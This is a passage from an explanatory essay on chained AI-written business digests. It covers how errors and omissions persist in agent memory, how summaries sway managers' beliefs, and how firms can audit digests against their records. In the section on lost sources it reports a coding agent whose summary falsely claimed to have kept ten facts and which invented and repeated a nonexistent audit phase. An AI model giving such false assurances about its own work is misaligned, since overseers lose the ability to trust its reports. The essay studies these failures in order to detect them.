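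Even the best combination would have improved the stored notes only a little. It admitted 46 of the 78 unsupported notes and about 294 of the 313 supported ones, so the unsupported share would have been 13.5%, compared with 20% with no check.

When the checkers saw more of the conversation, they kept more valid notes, but Gemma and Llama also accepted more unsupported ones. In a separate test with Qwen, the researchers paired false notes with passages that supported each part of the note but not the connection between the parts. Qwen accepted 65% to 88% of these notes, depending on the method of checking. With irrelevant passages instead, it accepted at most 10%. The claim that Sharon's network supports her academy looks convincing beside one passage about the academy and another about the network. A checker could easily make the same mistake with a digest assembled from tickets, calls and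 emails.

Requiring a more thorough check created the opposite problem, with some models rejecting most valid notes. When the models had to confirm four more statements, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's hardly changed. A firm that adds checklist items after a bad summary could end up with an agent that discards most of the notes it should keep.

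The errors that got through affected later answers. When the models were given a distorted note instead of a correct one, their failure rate rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. The rise is so large partly because the questions depended on the altered detail, but the models rarely treated the note as unreliable. In a small test with ordinary searches, Gemma gave misinformation every time the search returned an invalid note, and Qwen did so 96.2% of the time. A searchable store of digests carries the same risk, because an error in a May digest can resurface in an October forecast.

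### Lost sources and false assurances

A claim can also become more authoritative when an agent stores it. Suppose a competitor's salesperson tells the account manager that Ashdown is unhappy. If the agent writes only "Ashdown is unhappy" in the digest, the next run receives the claim without any sign that it came from someone with a reason to make it.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether AI-written notes give claims more authority than their sources justify. They used 350 pairs of conversations, mostly about airlines and shops. In one version of each pair, the user stated a claim directly. In the other, the same claim came from a source that didn't justify the intended use, such as a third party's report. They tried seven sets of note-writing instructions with each of seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes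 gave the weaker source's claim too much authority. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it never recorded those claims.

On average this happened in 17.8% of cases. Many of the other cases were harmless because the model left the claim out. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, the rate rose to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement by the user, it fell to 9.9%, and the models still kept almost as many of the claims. That result supports storing the attribution, such as "according to a competitor", with each claim in chained digests. By the same reasoning, an agent that reuses a sentence from last week's digest should cite the digest as the source, so that a later run doesn't treat the sentence as new evidence.

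Summaries can even contain false statements about their own contents. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) had a coding agent summarise its whole conversation whenever it ran out of room. The agent, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten facts once in a file that the test software then deleted. Afterwards it audited 64 program files, and its software condensed the conversation 108 times.

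The ten facts disappeared at the first summary, and 106 of the 108 summaries contained none of them. The other two contained all ten, because one of the agent's searches happened to bring them back. In a pilot run, a summary included the line "Maintained all 10 DECAY-FACTS" but none of the facts. One summary can't show how common such assurances are, but it does show why a firm shouldn't rely on the agent's own statement that nothing has changed since last week.

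Each summary contained either all of the facts or none of them, whereas in the model with a 0.95 survival rate, facts disappear one by one. A digest that loses whole topics at once could look complete for months and then omit everything about, say, unpaid invoices.

In a second run, Saha kept the ten facts in a separate store, and the software supplied them again after each of the 138 summaries, 85 of which contained none of them. Nothing else was protected this way, and the agent gradually lost track of the audit itself. It invented a "Phase 52" covering files 203 to 206, although the audit had only 16 phases and 64 files. Each later summary repeated this false plan, and the agent skipped two real phases and audited some files again. Saha built the memory tool and ran each version only once. The model was also small, so larger models may do better.

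### What slows the loss

An agent loses less information when it changes its notes cautiously. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found that merging old and new notes conservatively was the best default. Each additional layer of summarising or fact extraction still discarded information.

Leaving old notes untouched also causes errors, because true statements go out of date. If Ashdown moves its renewal from March to June, a digest that correctly gave the March date will mislead anyone who reads it later. Zhou and colleagues found that systems without a way to retire old entries returned stale facts, and that stores that only added new entries had trouble replacing specific old ones. Systems that stored facts as linked entries, often with dates, handled changed facts most reliably.

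Keeping the original records helps even when an agent repeatedly condenses its notes. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Hippocam that condenses older material many times but keeps the original text, which it can open when a summary lacks a detail. On a test with a long history of changing facts, Hippocam answered 41.0% of questions correctly with this access and 27.0% without it, so most of its answers were wrong even with the originals available.

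Condensing older history was useful too. When Zeng and colleagues had the system drop old text as it ran out of room instead of condensing it, accuracy on a test of choosing software tools fell from 78.7% to 65.7%. A firm's records grow every week, and an agent can't reread all of them for every digest, so a summary of last year may well be better than nothing about it.

Zhang and colleagues let four recent models freely inspect, revise and delete their notes as they worked through puzzles. All four did better with notes at first but got worse later.

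| Model | Without notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.0% | 58.0% | 48.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22.0% | 44.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 40.0% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which scored highest without notes, fell 12 and 10 points from their best results, while each of the other models fell 22. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still solved more puzzles than it had without notes. GPT-5.5 started so high that its notes could add little, and it ended 10 points below its starting score. Better models seem to lose less, but they still lose some, and stronger models have appeared since.

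In another of their experiments, agents that could either keep a raw record or condense it mostly kept it, and they generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to condense everything. Similarly, the example firm's agent could reopen the account manager's note on Ashdown before repeating that the customer is adding users. This would take more time and computing, but it would make that part of a chained digest closer to a fresh one.

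None of these experiments included a reader who knew the facts. At the example firm, Ashdown's account manager receives the digest every Monday and could reply that the customer has only expressed a hope. In the model of standing errors, a few such replies could raise the share of errors removed each week from 5% to 25%, as long as someone corrects the text the agent will read next.

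## How digests become shared beliefs

A wrong claim in the Monday digest becomes a shared belief only if managers read it, believe it and still remember it when they next make a decision together. Each manager must also expect the others to believe it.

There seems to be no published field study of managers who read AI digests week after week, although a longer search might find one. The closest is a trial that economists registered with the AEA RCT Registry, *Algorithms and the Reduction of Information Overload*. They randomly assigned the district managers of a large retail chain to three groups, some of which were to receive modified weekly reports from May to October 2026. The new reports contain targets that an algorithm calculates for each store's revenue and stock losses. Because these targets are numbers rather than AI-written prose, the trial won't show directly how digests affect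 readers. The best evidence on that comes from experiments with shoppers and web users.

### The effect of one reading

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four favourable, four unfavourable and four neutral results. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary. The researchers had told GPT-4o to cover only the benefits in some summaries and only the harms in others.

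Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a summary of the benefits rated it 0.38 points higher, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25 and 0.27). The average person who saw a favourable summary was more positive than about 60% of the people who saw none. The summaries had smaller effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, and only the summaries of harms had a statistically clear effect on either.

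GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and snippets already on the page, so they added no new information. A one-sided selection from balanced evidence was enough to change people's attitudes, even with all the evidence displayed beside it. A manager who reads a digest is usually less protected from this effect, because the tickets and call notes are in another system.

But these summaries were deliberately one-sided, and participants saw them once, answered within minutes, and had little reason to care about the answer. The experiment can't show whether a manager who formed a belief this way would still hold it two days later, or after talking to someone who knows the customer.

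Favourable summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic, but familiarity made no clear difference to how much unfavourable summaries changed attitudes. If managers respond similarly, the digest would most influence their views of other departments' work. The head of sales, for example, probably has few other sources of information about the support team and would struggle to notice a mistake about it.

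### Reading the summary first

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries with the material they summarise. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog lead, a baby's changing table and some bin bags for a friend. Participants first saw a description of each product. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Everyone rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited each summary into a positive and a negative version, so it could agree or conflict with the reviews.

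On average, the summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in the direction of its text. The estimates imply a shift of about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews and about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had much the same effect whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews moved attitudes about 0.7 points further than the summary did.

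The last result is encouraging for firms whose managers open the record, because it suggests that a customer's own words can change someone's mind even after a summary has influenced it. But managers who read the digest first may read nothing else that week. Harlow's account manager heard the customer first, on the calls, and would probably be harder for a digest to sway.

Participants also seem to have underestimated the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their rating more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28% of cases, nearly twice as often. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the true ratio is uncertain. They also report that in 27.8% of cases the summary had more influence on intentions to buy but the participant ranked the reviews higher. If all the percentages have the same base, adding the cases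 in which participants rightly ranked the summary higher would bring the share in which the summary had more influence to about 39%.

Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, either. Someone who reads a damning summary and then four damning reviews may find the reviews more convincing, although most of the fall in their rating came before they read them. Still, the result is a reason for caution about managers' own accounts of how they use a digest. A manager may sincerely say they only skim it and still get most of their picture of the customers from it.

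### Whether readers check

The fourth premise is that readers leave errors uncorrected, though many people say they check what AI tells them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its output very trustworthy. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked the output at least some of the time.

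One common way to check AI output was to compare it with other sources online, which doesn't work for a digest of internal business such as unpaid invoices. People may also overstate how carefully they check, and an answer of "at least some of the time" could mean once. Kelley and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which knowledge workers said they verified AI output, but also that a lack of time limited how critically they could think at work.

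Observed behaviour suggests that people check sources less when they are given a summary. Research by Chapekis and Lieb for the Pew Research Center, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in the results. Many of those users presumably had the answer they wanted, but a manager who finishes a digest may also feel that they have what they need, and so not check its sources.

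Managers would need to do very little checking if they spread it evenly. In the earlier model of standing errors, a chained digest settled at two errors if each run removed 25% of the old ones. With 12 managers reading the digest, each would need a 2.4% chance of catching and correcting any given error each week, because 1 − 0.976¹² is about 0.25. In a digest with twenty claims, each manager could reach that rate by properly checking one claim about every two weeks.

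Managers are unlikely to check claims at random, though. They will check the ones that surprise them, so a false alarm about a large customer might be corrected the same morning, while a mistaken "This quarter's renewals are on track" could go unnoticed for months. They also can't check what the agent left out. Sometimes only one reader would recognise an error. If Ashdown's account manager is on holiday, the other 11 managers have no reason to doubt that the customer is adding 50 users, and each may assume that somebody else has checked.

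The fourth premise therefore looks weak when a claim is surprising or the reader knows the subject firsthand. It is much more plausible when a digest omits something or makes an error that matches what managers already expect.

### What managers remember

A manager may read about a customer in May and set its budget in October, so memory matters too. The only evidence here on how AI summaries affect memory comes from a small experiment for a master's thesis in Milan. *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, by Profeti and Pinzauti, describes how 36 people read short articles, most of them with AI summaries. The summaries were either paragraphs or bulleted lists, and appeared before, during or after the reading.

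People given a summary of an article did better on multiple-choice questions about it, especially if the summary came first, but they did not recall more of the article unprompted. In a firm, a manager who reads summaries might correctly answer "Was Harlow asking about prices?" but not think of Harlow when asked which customers need attention.

Bulleted summaries also made people more likely to accept plausible but false answers, with odds 5.93 times as high as for paragraphs. For example, if 20% of people accepted a false answer after reading a paragraph, about 60% would accept it after reading bullets. Profeti and Pinzauti think that fragmented summaries make it harder for people to remember where information came from. Some of the 36 participants received no summary, so the comparison between formats rests on fewer people, and the true effect could be far smaller. Many digests use bullets,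 so this would be worth testing on a larger group.

Forgetting the source would matter even if managers remembered the content perfectly. For example, a manager may read in the digest that Harlow is in trouble, then hear the same from a colleague who read it there too. If she has forgotten that her own belief came from the digest, she may take the colleague's remark as confirmation instead of discounting it.

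### One source that passes for several

People may find a statement more credible when they have seen it before, even if they have no new evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. If this effect applies to workplace reports, readers would find "Ashdown is adding 50 users" more convincing with every Monday it stays in a chained digest. Neither the search experiment nor the shopping experiment repeated a summary over several weeks, so they can't show whether this happens.

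Repetition can also mislead managers who reason carefully but misjudge where their information comes from. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a large customer is in serious trouble, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The digest then warns of this. If such a warning is three times as likely when the customer is in trouble as when it isn't, it has a likelihood ratio of 3. The manager should multiply the odds by 3 to get 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%.

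Suppose the manager skips the digest but hears the warning from three colleagues, all of whom read it there. They are passing on one piece of evidence, so the probability should still be 43%. If the manager treats them as three independent sources, the odds become 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, and the probability rises to 87%.

| What the manager hears | Correct probability | If the manager counts every report as independent |
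|---|---|---|
| The digest's warning, once | 43% | 43% |
| The warning from three colleagues who all read the digest | 43% | 87% |
| The warning from two colleagues who read the digest and one who learned of it separately from the customer | 69% | 87% |

The last row assumes that the customer's own remark is as informative as the digest and independent of it. In both of the last two cases, the manager hears three colleagues say much the same thing, and can tell the cases apart only by asking them how they know.

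False reassurance builds up in the same way. Suppose the digest is three times as likely to report that a customer is content when the customer is safe as when there is trouble. One such report should lower the manager's estimate of the chance of trouble from 20% to 7.7%. Three reports that the manager counts as independent would lower it to 0.9%, and few managers would spend an afternoon on a risk that small.

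In the experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), many people counted overlapping signals as if they were separate, so their beliefs swung too far. The tendency varied a great deal between people, and the complexity of the problem appeared to be a major cause.

All 12 managers at the example firm know that they receive the same digest, so they might easily recognise when a belief they share comes from it. This is harder when a colleague remarks that Harlow seems unhappy without mentioning a source. It is harder still when the sales forecast, the board slides and an AI assistant's answer all draw on a stored copy of the digest, because a manager could consult all three and honestly claim to have checked, without having found any independent evidence.

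Colleagues who repeat the digest sometimes add evidence. If the account manager knows the customer well and repeats the warning without objecting, that is reason to believe it a little more, so the correct figure would be somewhat above 43%. A colleague from another department who has never spoken to the customer adds almost no evidence by repeating it.

Apparent agreement can also discourage people from looking further. In the shopping experiment, 89.3% of participants felt they had enough information when the summary and the reviews agreed, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. Feeling satisfied was reasonable there, because the reviews were separate evidence. A manager who hears colleagues repeat the digest may feel just as satisfied with much less evidence.

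### From the digest to the meeting

A digest that goes to everyone also gives managers reason to think their colleagues believe it. If the head of customer success told each of the other 11 managers privately that renewals were on track, none of them would know what the others had heard. When all 12 receive the same email, each can assume that the others know its contents, even though some may have deleted it unread. Managers who doubt a claim may then keep quiet, as they did about the 95% renewal figure.

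A digest can also influence what people talk about. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures*, a preliminary draft by Wong, Yi and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment with 1,105 listed Chinese companies. The companies held online sessions in April and May 2024 where investors could ask about their annual reports. For 762 of the companies, chosen at random, the researchers added a link to an AI summary of five points from the report. Those companies received an average of 19.86 questions, compared with 14.27 for the other 343.

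The researchers also produced summaries for the 343 companies but didn't show them to investors. For those companies, 50% of questions matched the summary's topics anyway. When investors could open the summary, 57% did, a modest increase.

The average link received only 23 clicks, equal to about 10% of attendance. A few readers may still have been enough to change the discussion, since everyone could see the questions once the company had answered them. At the example firm, three managers who read the digest closely could likewise set the agenda for nine who didn't.

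Investors who had asked nothing the previous year were the most likely to follow the summary's topics, while those who had asked questions before moved towards topics it didn't cover. If managers behaved the same way, newcomers would raise what was in the digest and experienced managers would raise what it left out. That would be a useful check as long as the experienced managers had other ways of learning about the customers.

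Summaries can mislead people about one another's opinions too. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made polarised social media discussions look balanced. A digest of a team's meetings might similarly mislead managers about how divided the team is.

### What managers believed before AI

Managers held inaccurate beliefs long before AI, so none of this shows that digests leave them worse informed than they were. In *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*, Mezias and Starbuck (2003) looked back on two decades of work. They concluded that few researchers had tested whether managers' perceptions were accurate, and that the existing studies showed these perceptions were often very inaccurate.

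*Opening Pandora's Box* (Starbuck and Mezias, 1996), an earlier review, describes two such studies from the 1970s, which compared managers' sense of how uncertain their markets were with measures of volatility from financial data. Accurate perceptions should have produced clearly positive correlations. The correlations ranged from −0.29 to +0.07 among 102 managers from 22 firms, and from −0.24 to +0.21 among 51 division heads at one conglomerate.

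Starbuck and Mezias cite a 1976 review by Payne and Pugh, which found that members of the same firm disagreed so much about its structure and culture that their average answer meant little. Their answers also matched objective measures only weakly, except on the firm's size. Higher-ranking members tended to see their firm more favourably.

Some of the apparent error may come from the research. When Starbuck and Mezias asked managers to place their organisations on a scale from "organic" to "mechanistic", one wrote back, "Do you mean do we grow it or do we make it?" Few managers would have understood the terms well enough to give an answer that could be judged right or wrong.

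However, vague wording can't easily explain the largest errors. Starbuck's slide *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions* gives results for executive MBA students. About 35% gave estimates within 11% of the truth. Another 35% were 75% to 100% too low, and 24% were 200% to 4,800% too high. People with more job experience did no better. At one very large firm, 40% to 80% of answers were "I don't know".

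A digest with the correct number would be a great improvement on an estimate that is several times too high, and Mezias and Starbuck list better technology among their remedies. It is less clear that a digest would help the managers who answered "I don't know", because they may ask someone for the figure but would have no reason to after reading a wrong one.

Direct evidence that AI summaries leave readers better informed is weaker than it once appeared. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported that summaries of company disclosures explained stock market reactions better than the full documents did. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 after a co-author could not reproduce key results.

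The experiment with Chinese companies is better evidence of a benefit. The companies with summaries attracted more questions and gave longer, more specific answers with more figures. Wong and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Cardinaels and colleagues in which automatic summaries did better than managers' own and led investors to more cautious valuations, as one would expect if managers tend to flatter their companies. But these results don't establish that the investors ended up with more accurate beliefs.

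More accuracy might not always help a firm. Sutcliffe and Weber (2003), in *The high cost of accurate knowledge*, found that companies whose executives had a moderately accurate view of their market outperformed those whose executives were either highly accurate or highly inaccurate. The survey found a correlation, so the accuracy may not have caused the performance. It also concerned markets, where a confident simplification might help executives act, whereas a firm would probably not gain from being wrong about which customers have paid.

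### Better individuals, worse groups

Starbuck and Mezias mention studies in which the average of many people's estimates was quite accurate although almost every individual was wrong. This happens when people's errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A digest gives every manager the same information, so it can make the group's average estimate less accurate even if it makes each manager more accurate.

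Suppose the 12 managers at the example firm each estimate what percentage of customers will renew this year. Without a digest, they rely on separate conversations and experiences, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of the 12 estimates then has a standard error of 10 ÷ √12, or about 2.9 points.

With a digest, each manager's error falls to 5 points. This combines a 4-point error in the digest's figure, which all 12 managers share, with an independent 3-point error in how each manager reads or adjusts it (4² + 3² = 5²). Averaging reduces only the independent error, so the error of the group's average is √(16 + 9/12), or about 4.1 points.

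| | Error of one manager | Error of the 12 managers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | 10 points | 2.9 points |
| The same digest | 5 points | 4.1 points |

Every manager is twice as accurate with the digest, but a budget based on their average estimate is about 40% further from the truth. They would also have less warning of the error, because their estimates would mostly fall within a few points of one another instead of differing enough to start an argument, as they would without the digest.

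The example assumes that managers pool their estimates. In many firms the chief executive's opinion counts for more than the other 11 managers' combined, so a digest that halves the chief executive's error is a clear gain there. The managers' errors before AI were probably not independent either, if senior people consistently took too favourable a view. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, but a digest might correct it.

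A firm could combine its managers' estimates with the digest's figure. If the 12 managers wrote down their estimates before opening the digest, their average would still have an error of 2.9 points. The midpoint between that average and the digest's figure would have an error of about 2.5 points, as long as the two errors were independent. This would probably work well in the first year. By the third, many of the managers' estimates would come from what they remembered of earlier digests, so the two figures would increasingly share the same mistakes.

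## Checking a digest against its sources

A firm can compare a digest with the record instead of waiting for managers to notice errors. The simplest way is to follow each claim's citation. If the digest says "Ashdown is adding 50 users", anyone who opens the account manager's note will see that Ashdown only hoped to add them. But following citations won't reveal that Harlow asked about prices three times, because the digest doesn't mention Harlow.

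Auditors have the same problem with company accounts. The PCAOB, the US regulator of public company auditors, warns in its audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor can't find items missing from an account by sampling the items in it. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor can start with shipping documents and check whether each shipment has a matching sale in the accounts. The equivalent for a digest is a source-side check, which means starting from items in the record and checking whether the digest reports them.

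Citations can mislead even about claims the digest includes. *ProvenAI* (2026), which measures how much each document influenced an AI's answer, notes that an answer's citations can all be genuine even when uncited passages shaped it. An agent might copy "Harlow is satisfied" from last week's digest and cite a recent ticket in which Harlow's staff were polite. A reader who opened the ticket would probably accept the claim.

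### Sampling claims

The systematic check that takes the least work is to draw claims at random and have someone compare each with the record. If 5% of all claims are wrong, the chance that n random claims include no wrong ones is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 claims this is 4.8%, so the firm has about a 95% chance of catching at least one error. If all 59 are correct, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

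Stricter targets require checking many more claims. Ruling out an error rate of 10% takes 29 claims with no errors, but ruling out 1% takes 299. PCAOB mentions 5% and 10% as failure rates an auditor might tolerate when testing a company's internal controls, depending on the other evidence available. The example firm's digests contain twenty claims a week, or 260 a quarter. Checking 59 of them at five minutes each would take about five hours.

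The sample should cover all 13 of the quarter's digests, because errors may cluster in a few of them, as they did in the coding agents' reports. Chained digests may also repeat the same sentence every week, so the firm should remove repeats before sampling to avoid checking the same claim more than once.

The arithmetic assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the firm's checker caught a third, checking 59 claims would give a 63% chance of finding an error instead of 95%, and the firm would need to check 179 claims for a 95% chance. Someone comparing one claim at a time with its source should do better than a physician reading a whole message, but would probably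 still miss some errors.

A random sample also gives every claim equal weight, although an invented reason for falling departures can do more harm than a wrong ticket count. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they judge sampling too risky, and to sample only the rest. The firm could likewise check every claim about a cause or about its ten largest customers, and sample the others.

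Comparing a digest's claims with the material the agent received tests whether the digest is faithful to that material, so a membership count based on contract dates would pass even if it were wrong. To test the count's accuracy, the checker would have to work out membership from the billing history, which takes far longer than five minutes.

### Sampling events

To estimate omissions, the firm can list the quarter's events that the digests should have reported, choose 50 at random and look for each one in the digests. If 12 are absent, the estimated omission rate is 24%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%. Checking 200 events would take four times the work and, if the rate were the same, narrow the interval to about 19% to 30%.

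The overall omission rate can hide differences between types of event. Suppose 30 of the 50 events were complaints and 20 were customers going quiet. If the digests missed three complaints and nine quiet customers, the omission rates are 10% and 45%. A gap that wide would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred samples, so even this small check could show that the agent was overlooking quiet customers, though it wouldn't detect a modest difference.

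The list must draw on login tables and payment records as well as tickets and calls, or the checker will miss the same customers the agent did. Even then, the list can't include events that nobody recorded.

This check takes more work than claim sampling, because someone has to search the records and list events before looking for them in the digests. Searching 13 one-page digests for an event then takes only a few minutes. The firm can reuse the list to test a different model or prompt on the same quarter.

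### Who decides what belongs in the digest

The omission rate depends heavily on who writes the list of events. If the writer included every support ticket, the digests would correctly omit nearly everything on the list.

People and models often disagree about what matters. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of details from medical consultations, their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, agreement between two models was 0.66, but this second test used a different pair of models and more details, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain. A clinician from outside the study later applied the same criteria to 12 findings, giving the same grade for nine and a grade one step away for the other three.

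The example firm could write its own criteria, such as "any customer paying over $10,000 a month whose logins fall by a third". The managers who use the digest should agree on the criteria before anyone looks at that quarter's digests, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a missing event was unimportant. The person who wrote the agent's prompt shouldn't write the criteria alone, because they could repeat a narrow definition of risk from the prompt, and the digest would then pass despite leaving out important events.

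The firm could use its account managers' old reports as the standard, but it would then also adopt their usual omissions. Lin and colleagues took a similar approach, training their software on clinicians' past summaries to predict what belongs in a new one. Each summary cost 3 to 13 cents and took under 20 seconds. When Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against the consultations they described, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind. Their standard was strict, since a short note can reasonably leave things out.

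### Writing the digest again

If the firm uses chained digests, it can also have an agent write a fresh digest from the records and compare the two. Claims that appear only in the chained digest may be old errors, while facts that appear only in the fresh one may have been dropped in an earlier run.

To test the claim about the 50 users, the fresh agent needs the records from the date when the claim first appeared. Ashdown's account manager wrote the note in May, so a digest written in September from that week's records wouldn't mention the 50 users whether or not the claim was true.

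Two digests also differ by chance. Suppose a fresh digest leaves out 30% of the correct claims in the chained one because the agent chose other facts. Six of 20 correct claims would then look suspicious. The firm could instead write three fresh digests and investigate only the claims missing from all three. If each choice of facts were independent, about 2.7% (0.3³) of the correct claims would look suspicious. In practice the agent's choices would overlap, so the firm would need to investigate more claims.

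Regenerating a digest and comparing it with the original can't reveal errors whose cause remains, such as counting members from contract dates, because both versions will contain them. Regeneration takes little staff time, but the agent has to process months of records, so a firm might do it once a quarter.

### Tracing a claim through several steps

When the digests disagree, the firm needs to know where the error entered. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method for tracing a claim back through every intermediate text to the original source. Suppose a quarterly digest says that Ashdown added 50 users. A language model looks for supporting sentences in the weekly digests, then in the daily digests behind them, then in the account manager's note. If the daily digest supports the claim but the note doesn't, the error probably entered when the agent wrote the daily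 digest.

The Microsoft researchers tested this on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. In the sensitive setting, the software rejected a claim as soon as one step failed to support it. In the cautious setting, it rejected a claim only after three failures in a row.

| | Books, sensitive | Books, cautious | News, sensitive | News, cautious |
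|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims it found | 86.5% | 70.8% | 89.8% | 55.9% |
| Rejected claims that were really unsupported | 44.1% | 75.6% | 55.1% | 84.5% |

In the sensitive setting, about half of the rejected claims were supported, so a person would have to review them. Giving a model the whole book and asking it to check each claim did much worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 31.2% of the unsupported claims, and GPT-4.1 Mini found 17.7%. All these models are old, and newer ones may narrow the gap.

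Tracing works only if the firm keeps every intermediate digest and set of notes. It should store them where its agents' ordinary searches can't find them, or the agents could pick up old errors and repeat them. Because tracing starts from claims in the final text, it can't find omissions.

Attaching a history to each claim would make it easier to trace, and may also keep its meaning from changing. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims that had neither supporting nor contradicting evidence through five steps. At each step, a small language model wrote a "verified summary" for the next, despite the lack of evidence. When the same model handled every step, 62.7% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. When each claim carried a record of its source, evidence, history and unsupported status, 97.0%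 did.

Without these records, a sequence of five different models kept the meaning of only 31.3% of claims. Most of the loss came at the fourth step, where the share fell from 79.3% to 41.6%, so the model at that step may have been responsible rather than the use of different models. Another model scored all the results. The records also required more structured output, which may have encouraged the models to copy claims instead of rewriting them. Preserving a claim also does not make it better supported.

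### A second model

The firm could have a different model write the second digest, instead of using the same model again, and compare the two versions. This is useful only if the two models make different mistakes, and research on other tasks suggests that different models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered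 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Each question in these tests offers only a few wrong answers, so models may pick the same one more often than they would in free text. The overlap also varies by task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed together on about 5% of questions in one mathematics test, but on none of 130 questions in a science test.

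In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence supports another, a task closer to checking a digest. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula the nine provided about as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which those people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

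The same correlation gives an estimate of how many omissions a second digest might catch. Suppose each model omits 24% of reportable events. If their omissions were independent, 5.8% of events (0.24²) would be missing from both digests. With a correlation of 0.39, about 12.9% would be missing from both (0.24² + 0.39 × 0.24 × 0.76). In the sample of 50, the second digest would therefore include between five and six of the 12 events missing from the first.

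It is uncertain whether omissions are that correlated. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared which facts different models put in their summaries. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families, so changing supplier won't necessarily produce a more independent digest. Newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini, the researchers' reference model, which may mean models are becoming more alike in which facts they include.

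A second digest doubles the work of writing, and someone still has to check the record to settle each disagreement. Comparing the two digests is more useful for finding possible errors than for confirming that either is accurate. If both models receive the results of the same query, they will both miss whatever the query left out.

### Test items

To check a digest against real records, the firm has to work out what the digest should have contained. It can avoid this by planting known facts in a copy of its records, running the agent on the copy, and checking which of those facts appear in the digest.

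For example, the firm could invent 40 customers of similar size who are about to leave. Twenty would complain in tickets or calls, and the other 20 would log in less and stop answering emails. If the digests named 18 of the first group and two of the second, the firm would know that its agent overlooks quiet customers, without waiting for real ones to leave.

The firm chose how many customers of each kind to invent, so the test can't give a realistic overall omission rate. To estimate one, the firm would have to weight the omission rate for each kind by how common that kind is among real customers. If 60% of customers who leave complain first and 40% go quiet, and the digests omit 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, then they miss 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90%, or 42%, of the customers who leave.

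Good test items are hard to build. An invented customer who is leaving needs plausible invoices, logins and emails, and an item that clashes with the surrounding records may stand out to the agent more than a real event would. Fox and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed known facts from accurate medical notes to test automated checkers. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

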